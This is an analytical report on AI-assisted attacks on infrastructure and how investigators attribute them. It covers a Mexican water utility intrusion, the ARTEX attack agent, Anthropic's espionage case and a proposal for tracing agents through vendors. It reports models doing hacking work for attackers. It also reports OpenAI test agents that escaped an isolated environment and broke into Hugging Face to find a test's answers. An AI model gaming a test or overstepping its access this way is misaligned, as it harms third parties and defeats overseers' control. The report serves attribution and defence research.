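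The EU adopted cyber sanctions against Russia that day. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) announced measures against 30 people and two entities, one of them for cyberattacks on governments, infrastructure and companies. By early December, however, there was no public sign that the EU had adopted the sanctions on Iran.

Barrot said France would do what it considered useful and proportionate to deter anyone, "in Iran or elsewhere", from repeating the attack, according to Xinhua's *Le MAE français menace de prendre des mesures contre l'Iran* (2026). AFP's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026) adds that France might take measures it would not make public. Secret retaliation could deter Iran if Iran understands what it is for. It can't deter imitators elsewhere who never hear about it, and they are a large part of the problem because the method is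 so simple.

It is too early to judge whether the threat has worked. The November wave came a week before France accused anyone, so it doesn't show that the accusation failed. But three weeks without a public accusation from any government may have somewhat encouraged the attackers.

### What AI might have added

No investigator is publicly known to have established that AI played a part in either wave. CERT-FR does not mention AI in its account of the October attack. On 2 November Eggers said the Belgian centre did not yet know whether the attackers had used AI. Eggers was worried about a general "huge rise" over the previous six months in vulnerabilities found and exploited with AI. That rise may be a good reason to investigate whether the refrigeration attackers used AI, but it isn't evidence that they did.

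The October attack did not require AI. According to CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh already had software for finding and controlling industrial equipment from several manufacturers by June 2024. Ordinary software can repeat the same action at hundreds of sites, so the scale of an attack doesn't show that an AI agent was involved.

If the attackers used no AI, then attacks that caused at least 15 fires and millions of euros' worth of damage were already possible without it. In that case, as with the Polish train stops, AI could do little to lower the barrier to such attacks, and the number of willing attackers and exposed devices would matter much more. Anyone who blames AI for the next wave would have to show that those attacks went beyond what attackers could already do in October 2026.

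If the attackers used AI, it probably saved them labour. Shahid Kaveh has also experimented with AI, but groups without its years of practice could make the same saving. More groups could then run such campaigns at once, and each incident would have more plausible suspects. Suspicion would still tend to fall on a unit with Shahid Kaveh's record, which, by the logic of *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, would make attacking safer for everyone else.

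AI would also affect some of the French evidence more than the rest. An agent can work without leaving any Farsi behind, and it might choose different tools from the ones its operators usually prefer. But it still has to reach its targets through servers that somebody controls. Servers like these linked the refrigeration attack to the other reconnaissance. That link is the strongest item on the French list and the most likely to remain available if an AI agent carries out a future attack.

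## AI in attackers' hands: a Mexican water utility and American controllers

In January 2026, an AI model searching the office network of a Mexican water utility found a server linked to the utility's control systems, identified it as important and tried unsuccessfully to log in. In August, American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to prepare attacks on industrial controllers. By November, nearly 3,000 servers were running an open-source agent that can carry out most steps of a break-in. No one has shown that AI caused physical damage in any of these cases, and most of the people behind them remain unidentified.

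### The intrusion in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. In late February, researchers at Gambit, the company that later investigated the LA Metro attack, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Gambit asked Dragos to study the files about the water utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written, and published its findings in May. Its summary, *AI in the Breach*, is the best public account of what the AI did.

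The attacker used two commercial products. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, planned the intrusion with the attacker and wrote, tested and ran the tools. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it as the attacker reported what had and hadn't worked.

Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found an industrial gateway among the servers, which passes data between the plant's equipment and the office and lets staff monitor and control that equipment. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for control systems or told it anything about them, but Claude worked out what the gateway was, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It then made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos saw no sign that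 the attacker had got into the operational technology (OT) network.

It is less clear who decided to attack the gateway. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the attacker was looking for data to steal, learned that the network contained a way into the OT, and then told Claude to attack it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from a security group for water companies, says Claude recommended the login attempts and then made them. Both could be true if Claude suggested the attack and the attacker agreed. Dragos' summary describes Claude's analysis as independent but doesn't say who approved the attack.

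Dragos claims more in its advertising than in its analysis. The download page for the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, describes an AI that "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted" control systems. "Identified" and "assessed" are fair, but "targeted" suggests that the AI chose to attack a water utility, when a person had chosen the utility, broken in and set the task. In the summary, Dragos writes that it does not currently see autonomous AI compromising or disrupting infrastructure, and that current models give attackers no new OT-specific abilities. SecurityWeek's headline, *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, describes the event better.

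The intrusion therefore belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale, between an AI-assisted attack and an AI-operated one. Claude did most of the technical work, but a person kept giving it tasks and reacting to the results. Claude acted most independently when it searched the office network.

### What Claude saved the attacker

Dragos estimates that Claude cut the time to build tools from days or weeks to hours. Claude also recognised the gateway within hours of getting into the office network, and Dragos says a person would have taken considerably longer. Both comparisons are the judgments of experienced investigators, since nobody can rerun the intrusion without AI to see how long the same attacker would have taken.

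Sandworm spent most of the time before its first blackout learning to run control systems it had already reached. The Monterrey attacker saved time breaking in but never reached that stage. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker understood industrial systems, so Claude did supply knowledge the attacker lacked. But recognising a gateway takes much less knowledge than working out which pumps it controls, what would happen if they stopped, and how the staff would respond.

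AI's larger effect may be to change who attacks OT. This attacker had come for data and had no known interest in machinery. Thieves have long broken into utilities' office networks, and many would have passed over a server they didn't recognise. If AI tools now point out such servers, more people will try to log in to them, including some who never planned sabotage and have little idea what the equipment does. Such people are hard to deter with threats aimed at saboteurs. Victims will also struggle to judge their intent, since a thief's impulsive login attempt can look much like a state's preparation for war.

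Sensible passwords were enough to stop the attempt in Monterrey. Dragos argues that defences limited to keeping intruders out will become less effective as models improve, so companies should also watch their control networks for intruders. That may be good advice, but Dragos sells such monitoring, and the Monterrey case is stronger evidence for sensible passwords. It was a small success for deterrence by denial, which worked without anyone knowing who the attacker was.

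### A well-documented attacker without a name

Gambit and Dragos saw more of this attacker's working method than investigators usually do, but they still don't know who the attacker was. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. Researchers linked the Iranian railway attack to Indra by finding earlier versions of the same malware. That approach was unlikely to work in Monterrey, because Claude had written the tools for this attack using publicly known techniques. A similar program in another victim's network might come from the same person, or from someone else who had asked a model for something similar.

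The Spanish output is weak evidence of the attacker's identity. It suggests someone who reads Spanish, but hundreds of millions of people do, and anyone can ask a model to answer in another language. A local criminal, a foreign intelligence service or an activist could have chosen the dozen Mexican victims.

The attack was still traceable even though the attacker used AI. The attacker left behind the files that Gambit found, and Rid and Buchanan thought this kind of carelessness produced the best evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI may also hold account records that neither Gambit nor Dragos could see. But the files mainly showed how the attacker worked, and nobody has publicly matched them to a person, let alone a sponsor.

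### The August warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint warning about controllers made by the German company Siemens. It reports that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to study controllers in the United States and develop ways of attacking them. The agencies called this an active threat and "not a theoretical risk". The hackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

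They judged that the hackers were probably doing long-term reconnaissance to develop their abilities and prepare to disrupt physical operations later. They did not report that any plant had stopped or any equipment had broken. The warning was therefore about preparation, and the hackers' intention is an inference. Spies also study industrial equipment, and a government that finds intruders in its systems can't be sure whether they mean to use what they learn next month, in a future war or never.

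The agencies' strongest claim about AI is that it is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts for industrial control systems. They published no figures to support this and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. CERT Polska had at least pointed to nonsensical comments in LazyWiper's code. The American agencies may have much better evidence, including from victims and intelligence sources, but outsiders cannot check how large the reduction is.

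The claim is plausible for the task it describes, since AI can write scripts quickly. But a hacker can write a script that changes a value in a controller without knowing whether that value matters, and the agencies also describe hackers who were still reading information from controllers to understand the plants around them. Evidently, they still had to learn about each target even with AI.

On this evidence, the activity was AI-assisted. The agencies describe people using code that AI wrote, and don't mention an agent choosing plants or deciding what to do inside them.

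### Why the agencies named no one

The August warning mentions only "threat actors", without naming a group or country. But earlier in the year, several of the same agencies had blamed an Iranian-affiliated group for disrupting controllers in several sectors and causing financial losses, according to Briefly's *Iran-linked hackers disrupt operations at US critical infrastructure sites*.

The agencies may not have known who was responsible, or may have been watching several unrelated groups. They may have known and withheld the name to protect a source. Or they may have thought, as SANS and E-ISAC did after the first Ukrainian blackout, that plant operators could act on the warning without it. The published text isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

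The August warning doesn't connect the activity to CyberAv3ngers, the persona of the Iranian unit that France blames for the refrigeration attacks, and someone else could have used the same public information and the same AI products. Readers might still suspect Iran because *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) mentions the warning, and because the American security company Palo Alto Networks later worked with Siemens' security team on a study of CyberAv3ngers.

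A warning that doesn't name the attackers still helps deterrence by denial if companies disconnect or protect their controllers, but it does little for deterrence by punishment. The hackers learned that someone had noticed them, which may have worried them, but they also learned that the US government was unable or unwilling to say who they were.

### The Iranian group's AI tools

Iran-linked hackers have a longer public record of using AI. In July 2026, Recorded Future (2026), an American company that tracks hackers, warned that AI was making threats from Iran "more scalable and harder to attribute". It found that these hackers had used AI to develop malware and research industrial control systems, but it found no indication that Iran had developed fully autonomous models. An analyst at the company told Cybersecurity Dive that AI had "compressed the distance between intent and action" without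 making Iran a fundamentally different cyber power.

In November, Recorded Future reported signs that a hacking group it calls GreenJuliett was running AI tools on its own servers, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). These included a gateway program that gives users access to several AI models through a single interface, and chat applications for Persian speakers. Recorded Future believes GreenJuliett is probably part of Shahid Kaveh, the unit behind CyberAv3ngers. Two years before the report, OpenAI had banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers that had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and draft scripts.

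Recorded Future isn't certain that the group's operators used those servers, though it thinks they likely did. Other servers in the group's network had been communicating with machines that host Claude, but the company has not confirmed that anyone misused it. It also has not tied the group's servers to the French refrigeration attacks or, as Sabin points out, determined whether AI played a part in them. Researchers did not see what anyone did with the tools, and an office in Tehran could use the same software to translate documents.

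A group that runs AI tools on its own servers may still depend on an American or Chinese company to run the model, because those tools can include a gateway program that passes requests on to a commercial model. The traffic to Claude's hosts suggests that this group might. In that case, the model provider could still have records, although the group's move to its own servers would make them harder to connect to individual users. If the group ran an open-weight model itself, no provider would have such records, but Recorded Future has not reported that it does this.

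A banned ChatGPT account was visible mainly to OpenAI, but the new arrangement also let Recorded Future, an outside company, spot the group's own servers and see that they were meant for Persian speakers. This suggests that a group that builds its own AI system has more equipment to hide. The July claim that AI makes threats harder to attribute could still be true, because clues of this kind are easy to fake or hide.

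On the public evidence, the group is at the AI-assisted end of the scale. It has probably used AI for research and scripting, and may now do so routinely, but nobody has published evidence that it has let an agent run an attack on a control system.

### Six dollars or eighteen months

Two recent figures suggest very different costs for such attacks. Sean Tufts, a technology chief at the industrial security company Claroty, told Sabin that the company had spent six months researching refrigeration equipment manually, then used AI to recreate that work in 28 minutes for about $6. The equipment came from a manufacturer whose products the attackers had hit in France.

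That is a large saving if it holds in general, but Claroty was repeating work it had already solved. Its staff knew that there was something to find, what to ask for and how to check the result. A newcomer would also have to pay for failed attempts. The $6 covers only the use of the model, not the people, the equipment or any attempt to use the findings against a real shop. Claroty also sells protection against such attacks, and it has not published enough about this test for others to repeat the comparison fairly.

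By contrast, the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months building the means to tamper with controllers from several manufacturers, according to a 30 November report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, cited in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). In 2023 the group was putting slogans on operators' screens. It has since learned to alter what controllers do and what operators see, and its targets have included American water utilities and Britain's energy sector. It rented more than 65 servers from six European hosting companies for this work.

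An experienced, state-backed group with access to AI for at least some of that time still needed about as long as Sandworm spent preparing the 2015 blackout. AI may still have saved it time. The group might have needed three years without AI, and it was building a collection of tools for repeated use, while Sandworm was preparing one attack. But research is evidently only part of the work. The group also had to rent servers, obtain engineering software and learn to work with several kinds of equipment, and a model that speeds up reading manuals helps with only some of that.

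Attackers' motives may explain more of the recent rise in attacks than lower costs do. Iran and the United States are at war, and Tufts, who said the hackers have "taken the gloves off," thinks geopolitics is driving a bigger increase in industrial hacking than AI is. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sees a change in both Iranian hackers' abilities and their willingness to use them. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks has seen more probing of industrial equipment on the internet but finds it hard to say how much of it AI is driving. He also says Iranian-aligned groups have recently become less vocal about their operations, which fits Shahid Kaveh's silence after the attack on French shops.

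### An attack agent that anyone can copy

In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, an open-source program meant for companies to test their own defences. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the program uses whichever AI model the user has connected to divide the goal into steps, carry them out, read the results and decide what to try next. It can do this against many targets at once. Recorded Future found records on a server its operator had left exposed of an agent issuing about 7,000 commands and noting more than 1,000 facts about its target.

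Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for the attackers' crimes and withdrew the program on 8 October. By then other people had copies. According to IntelFusions, Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running ARTEX on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November, in 58 countries.

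These counts cover only servers that researchers could see, and they don't directly measure the number of attacks. Security staff also use ARTEX for its original purpose, one attacker may run several servers, and some attackers hide theirs. Only about one in six servers stayed up for the whole 30 days, which helps explain why another count is much higher. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites 8,427 ARTEX control panels that appeared at any time between June and late November, about 90 percent of them after the developer had withdrawn the program. All the counts support the modest conclusion that taking down the original did not stop the spread.

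In the known attacks with ARTEX, hackers sought data, access or money. They stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. A group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX after compromising a supplier of IT management software, and its agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The security company CrowdStrike linked another Chinese group to a campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The hackers planted malware at nine of them, a success rate below 5 percent, which is acceptable when each attempt requires few resources.

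Some of the intrusions went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. Sandworm moved slowly enough that the Ukrainian companies had months to find the intruders. A utility facing ARTEX might have only a few hours, at least for the part of the attack in its office network.

### The FBI's warnings

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, lists energy and manufacturing among the sectors that hackers had targeted with ARTEX. The bureau thinks the program lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex intrusions against several targets at once. On 5 December it widened the warning to similar programs. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" on several infrastructure sectors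 since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

A person still decides whom to attack in these "largely automated" campaigns. The FBI's November warning says that ARTEX needs little human involvement after someone has set the objective. The Hacker News reports that in the campaigns documented so far, people chose the targets and also oversaw the runs. The two accounts differ on how closely people supervise the programs. The attacks are AI-operated, to a greater degree than anything at the Monterrey utility or in the public record on Iran.

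The incidents involving AI agents are also the furthest from physical machinery. The American cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" involving agentic attack programs at government bodies and infrastructure organisations. These could include attacks on office systems, such as a power company's billing department, and CISA does not say that any agent reached a control system. The FBI's advice is mainly about websites, cloud services and suppliers' systems, which suggests attacks on office IT. CISA also says that the programs use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, only faster and against more organisations.

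The most autonomous attacks have made break-ins easier, but there is still no evidence on whether they have done the same for sabotage. CISA gives no count of incidents and doesn't separate attempts from successes. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. If an agent had got into a plant's controls and done nothing there, the public might not have heard about it.

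### Known groups behind a shared tool

Investigators can sometimes still identify attackers who use AI agents. Within weeks, Microsoft and CrowdStrike each linked a campaign that used ARTEX to a group the company already knew. Using an agent doesn't erase investigators' records of a group's servers, victims and habits. Dragos found no such records for the attacker in Monterrey.

However, use of the program reveals little about who is behind an attack. Greig reports that both criminals and states use it. Most of the attackers' copies that researchers have examined run on cheap Chinese models, but a thief in Europe could use the same models, and neither the models nor the developer's nationality connects an attack to Beijing. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal other people's access to AI models, then using that access to search for more accounts to steal. A model provider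 that looks up the account behind such an attack may therefore find another victim, much as investigators in Lin's story find Karen.

Skinner notes that the FBI did not identify anyone responsible or announce any arrests or charges when it issued its December warning. A power company that finds ARTEX in its network would learn less from it about the intruder than the American firm iSight learned from BlackEnergy, which iSight traced to Sandworm about two weeks after the first Ukrainian blackout.

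## Tracing an attack to the AI system and its operator

When an AI agent carries out an intrusion, investigators must identify the model it used and who was running it. Two cases show how they can do this, although neither was an attack on physical infrastructure. In 2025 Anthropic caught spies using its product and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and nobody realised for more than a week that the agents had come from a test at OpenAI. In both cases, the company running the model had evidence that the victims could not see.

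### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts, and alerted victims and authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

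People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Anthropic thinks people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, such as whether to move from studying a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

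The campaign was therefore AI-operated, but these figures leave out some of the human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did beforehand. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a discovery. Klein thinks the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

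Anthropic's report calls the attackers Chinese state-sponsored without explaining how the company knew. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. In December 2025, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave more in sworn testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the attackers used to disguise their connections to Claude. Klein said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. Anthropic's usage logs also showed that the users mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, had weekends off, and stopped for a Chinese holiday.

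Mandiant and American prosecutors had used much the same kinds of evidence against the Chinese army unit in Shanghai more than ten years earlier. Working hours still helped, even though a machine did most of the work, because people had to start each operation and approve its important steps, and Anthropic could see when they did. A victim would have seen mainly the agent's activity, which continued for hours between approvals, so this evidence was now in the provider's logs rather than on the victim's network. Working hours are not conclusive, since Taiwan, Singapore and Perth share China's time zone, though the holiday narrows the possibilities.

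Outsiders could check very little of this. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no technical traces, so other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared such traces privately with partners. China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making claims without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

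France's accusation against Iran over the refrigeration attacks had a similar weakness, but in the Anthropic case a private company held the evidence. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. The attribution may still be right, but a country deciding whether to impose sanctions would want its own investigators to see the logs.

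Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose Claude, an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. Saade suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. But the hackers tried to hide by splitting the work among many accounts and pretending to be security testers. Graham's simpler explanation is that they probably used Claude because it was good at the job.

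### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

But Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents had used, or even whether a provider hosted it or the attacker ran an open-weight model. As in Monterrey, investigators could describe the attacker's work in detail without knowing who was behind it. Commercial models' safeguards also blocked requests containing real attack data, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines for the analysis.

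Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement and described an attacker "bound by no usage policy". This was a reasonable assumption, but nobody had ordered an attack. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out of that environment and looked for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers and broke in to cheat. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

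The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert flagged odd behaviour on OpenAI's research systems, but staff saw no connection to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its role the next day.

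The companies found the source of the Hugging Face breach four days after its public disclosure, while Check Point Research took five weeks to connect the Iranian railway attack to Indra. The Hugging Face case was quick because OpenAI investigated and disclosed its model's role. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the admission less than a week after Hugging Face had called the model unknown. A hostile government could have found the same files and kept quiet.

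Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server's name. The name alone would have been weak evidence, because attackers can hijack a server or plant its name. The matching credentials were much stronger evidence, because both companies had records of them. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

The case shows how reasoning from motive can mislead investigators. They normally ask who would gain from an attack, and few would have suspected an AI system trying to cheat on an exam. If the agents had broken into a power company during an international crisis, officials would probably have suspected hostile states first. But an entire intrusion by agents can be an accident. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that OpenAI had tried to prevent this one. Tracing such an accident to its source does not settle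 who is legally responsible for it.

### What AI takes out of the evidence

Programmers have habits that investigators can recognise, and AI-written code may contain none of them. CERT Polska could not identify anyone from LazyWiper, a program used in the Polish attacks that was probably written by AI. AI also makes malware easier to replace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any that had been caught. Investigators may find less in common between two such versions than if the group had reused its code.

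Language also becomes less useful for identifying attackers, because a model can write fluent phishing emails for someone who barely speaks the language, without the mistakes or slang that might have revealed the writer's background. The timing of activity no longer reveals the operator's working hours if the agents need no approval. Anthropic found one group in China whose collection and research systems kept running while their owners were away.

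An attack's sophistication used to help investigators rule out less skilled suspects. Anthropic now thinks sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because individuals have run campaigns that would have needed skilled teams a year earlier. This applies to break-ins and data theft, but nobody has shown that it applies to an attack as demanding as Stuxnet.

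*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that agents complicate attribution because they don't behave predictably. Older hacking software followed set rules, but an agent given the same task twice may go about it differently, so two attacks by one operator may not look alike.

But some of the lost evidence was never very reliable. American prosecutors blamed Sandworm's unit for the 2018 Winter Olympics attack, but the malware used in it, Olympic Destroyer, contained false clues. Some researchers found similarities to North Korean malware, and others to Chinese or Russian code. The security company Kaspersky then showed that the most convincing link to North Korea was a forgery. The attackers had copied a hidden record of development tools from a North Korean program, but those tools were too old to have produced Olympic Destroyer.

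People forged that evidence without AI, and investigators caught them because the forgers made a mistake. AI may make convincing imitations easier to produce. This would affect investigators who already distrusted a single resemblance in code less than those who relied on one.

### What a model provider can see

An AI provider may have the user's instructions, session times, IP addresses, and payment and account details. Together, these records can be far more informative than malware left on a victim's computer, because the instructions may show what the attacker wanted to do but couldn't, as well as what the attacker did. That could help a government judge intent after a small or failed attack on a power grid.

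The provider can sometimes identify individuals. Anthropic identified two members of the Chinese group with the unattended systems as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Mandiant was much less sure of the real names of the army hackers it tracked in 2013.

Even so, it is unclear whether the students had a sponsor. They ran a program that collected foreign military and government material of the kind a state would want, but they concentrated their hands-on hacking on victims inside China, which is strange for a foreign intelligence operation. They might have been working for the state, for a contractor or for themselves. In most of the infrastructure cases, investigators named a sponsor without publicly naming the individual hackers. Here a company apparently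 found the hackers but could not show who, if anyone, had sent them.

Account records can also mislead. Software usually connects to a commercial model with a secret code called an API key, which identifies the account to charge. Criminals steal and resell these keys. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacktivist had used only stolen keys during a month of attacks on European political parties and media, which mixed this activity with the owners' normal use. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

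When attackers use stolen access, such as the access that hackers stole using ARTEX, the payment details lead to another victim. The logs may still be useful, since Anthropic could see enough to describe the hacktivist as a single French speaker.

Models' output also has recognisable patterns, such as the odd comments that CERT Polska found in LazyWiper. These patterns can help identify which model was used, but not who used it, because thousands of customers may share the same model.

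Of these additions, only the habits remain if an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, because no provider then has the instructions, account or payment details. Who runs the model matters because a hosting company that offers open-weight models to customers also has accounts and may keep logs. An attacker who rents machines to run a model may leave billing records with the rental company, but those reveal little about what the attacker asked the model to do.

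An intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell from outside which situation applies. The Israeli company Dream found that the agents ran on open-source control software, and Just Security reports that suspicion fell on groups linked to China. But that software can also connect to a commercial model, so a provider may have had the records.

Until recently, according to Happe and colleagues, only models available through their makers' services were good enough to carry out a break-in on their own, which gave attackers a good reason to risk using them. They cite newer research suggesting that small models, which attackers can run themselves, are becoming competitive. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had caught the 2025 campaign because the attackers "had to use our systems". Defenders have that advantage only while the models attackers can run themselves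 are noticeably worse.

### An illustration with odds

An invented example gives a sense of how much a lost clue matters. Suppose investigators have narrowed an attack down to two groups, A and B, and consider them equally likely. The code resembles A's earlier work, and they judge this resemblance four times as likely if A is responsible as if B is. The attackers' working hours favour A by 5 to 1, and the motive favours A by 3 to 1. If the clues are independent, the investigators can multiply them:

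4 × 5 × 3 = 60

The odds are now 60 to 1 that A did it, or about 98 percent. If AI wrote the code and the coding-style clue is gone, the odds fall to 5 × 3, or 15 to 1, which is still about 94 percent. If agents also worked around the clock, the clue from working hours is gone too, and only the motive is left. The odds are then 3 to 1, which means there is a one in four chance that B was responsible, and few governments would want to retaliate on that basis.

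A provider's record that favoured A by 20 to 1 would raise the odds from 3 to 1 back to 60 to 1. The record would be much weaker evidence if B was known to use stolen accounts.

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. If B tried to frame A, it might have copied both A's code and A's working hours, and counting these as separate clues would make the investigators far too confident. They would also be wrong if neither A nor B was responsible. Someone investigating the Hugging Face intrusion could have found odds of 60 to 1 for one hostile state over another, even though the agents had come from OpenAI.

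### A proposal for tracing agents through the vendor

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered their connection by comparing their findings after both had investigated. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a routine way to make such a match. According to the paper, a victim sees what an agent does but not whose account it uses, while the model provider sees the account but not what the agent does to others.

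Under the proposal, a victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or an online platform's abuse team. That body puts distinctive content where the agent will read it and records when it does. It then asks vendors to search their logs for the content within a short period around that time. Each vendor scores the sessions active in that period and ranks those that match. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account holders, or pass the results on for further investigation or legal action. Because the vendor runs the search itself, the authorised body doesn't see unrelated customers' conversations.

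The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference number. In the tests, the researchers recovered every reference code they placed in a conversation and every random identifier they placed in a hacking exercise, as long as the operator did not filter what the agent read. Such markers would suit a case like OpenAI's, where the operator wasn't trying to hide.

An operator trying to hide can have incoming text reworded before the model sees it, which destroys an exact string. Chocron and colleagues therefore use combinations of broader features, such as a page's purpose and layout or a caller's mood. Each feature is common, but a particular combination may be rare within a short period, so the vendor looks for a session that contains enough of the features.

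The researchers tested this on web pages, simulated conversations and an agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking challenges. They planted five features each time and counted a match if the vendor's software found at least four, or at least three for conversations. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knew the full list of possible features, but not which five were in use, and tried to change them all.

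| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording did little to help a hacking agent evade detection, but a well-informed operator could evade it more than a quarter of the time. In conversations, such an operator usually succeeded. Detection was harder to evade on web pages, probably because they repeat the same information in several places.

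Evasion also makes the agent less effective, because the operator is altering information the agent needs. In separate hacking tests with six or seven planted features, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent and from 31 to 9 percent. An operator could instead discard anything suspected of containing markers, but would also lose 43 percent of harmless sessions in the hacking test and 84 percent of harmless conversations.

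That drawback may deter some attackers more than others. Hackers who used ARTEX for mass campaigns already tolerated many failures, so they might accept a less capable agent. A saboteur who needs to get into one particular power station has more to lose from an agent that misreads what it finds.

Even a small false-match rate produces many false matches when a vendor has many sessions. Suppose 10,000 sessions are active during the search period and one belongs to the attacker. At the rate measured for the hacking agent, about 360 innocent sessions would also match. Requiring more features to match reduces this number but misses more attackers. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a list of candidates for people to review. Reviewing that list is much easier than searching millions of sessions, but being on it is not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

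The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones used for comparison, which gave the software more data to analyze, and the researchers did not control for this. They estimated false matches in hacking from only 150 sessions. No test used a commercial vendor's real logs.

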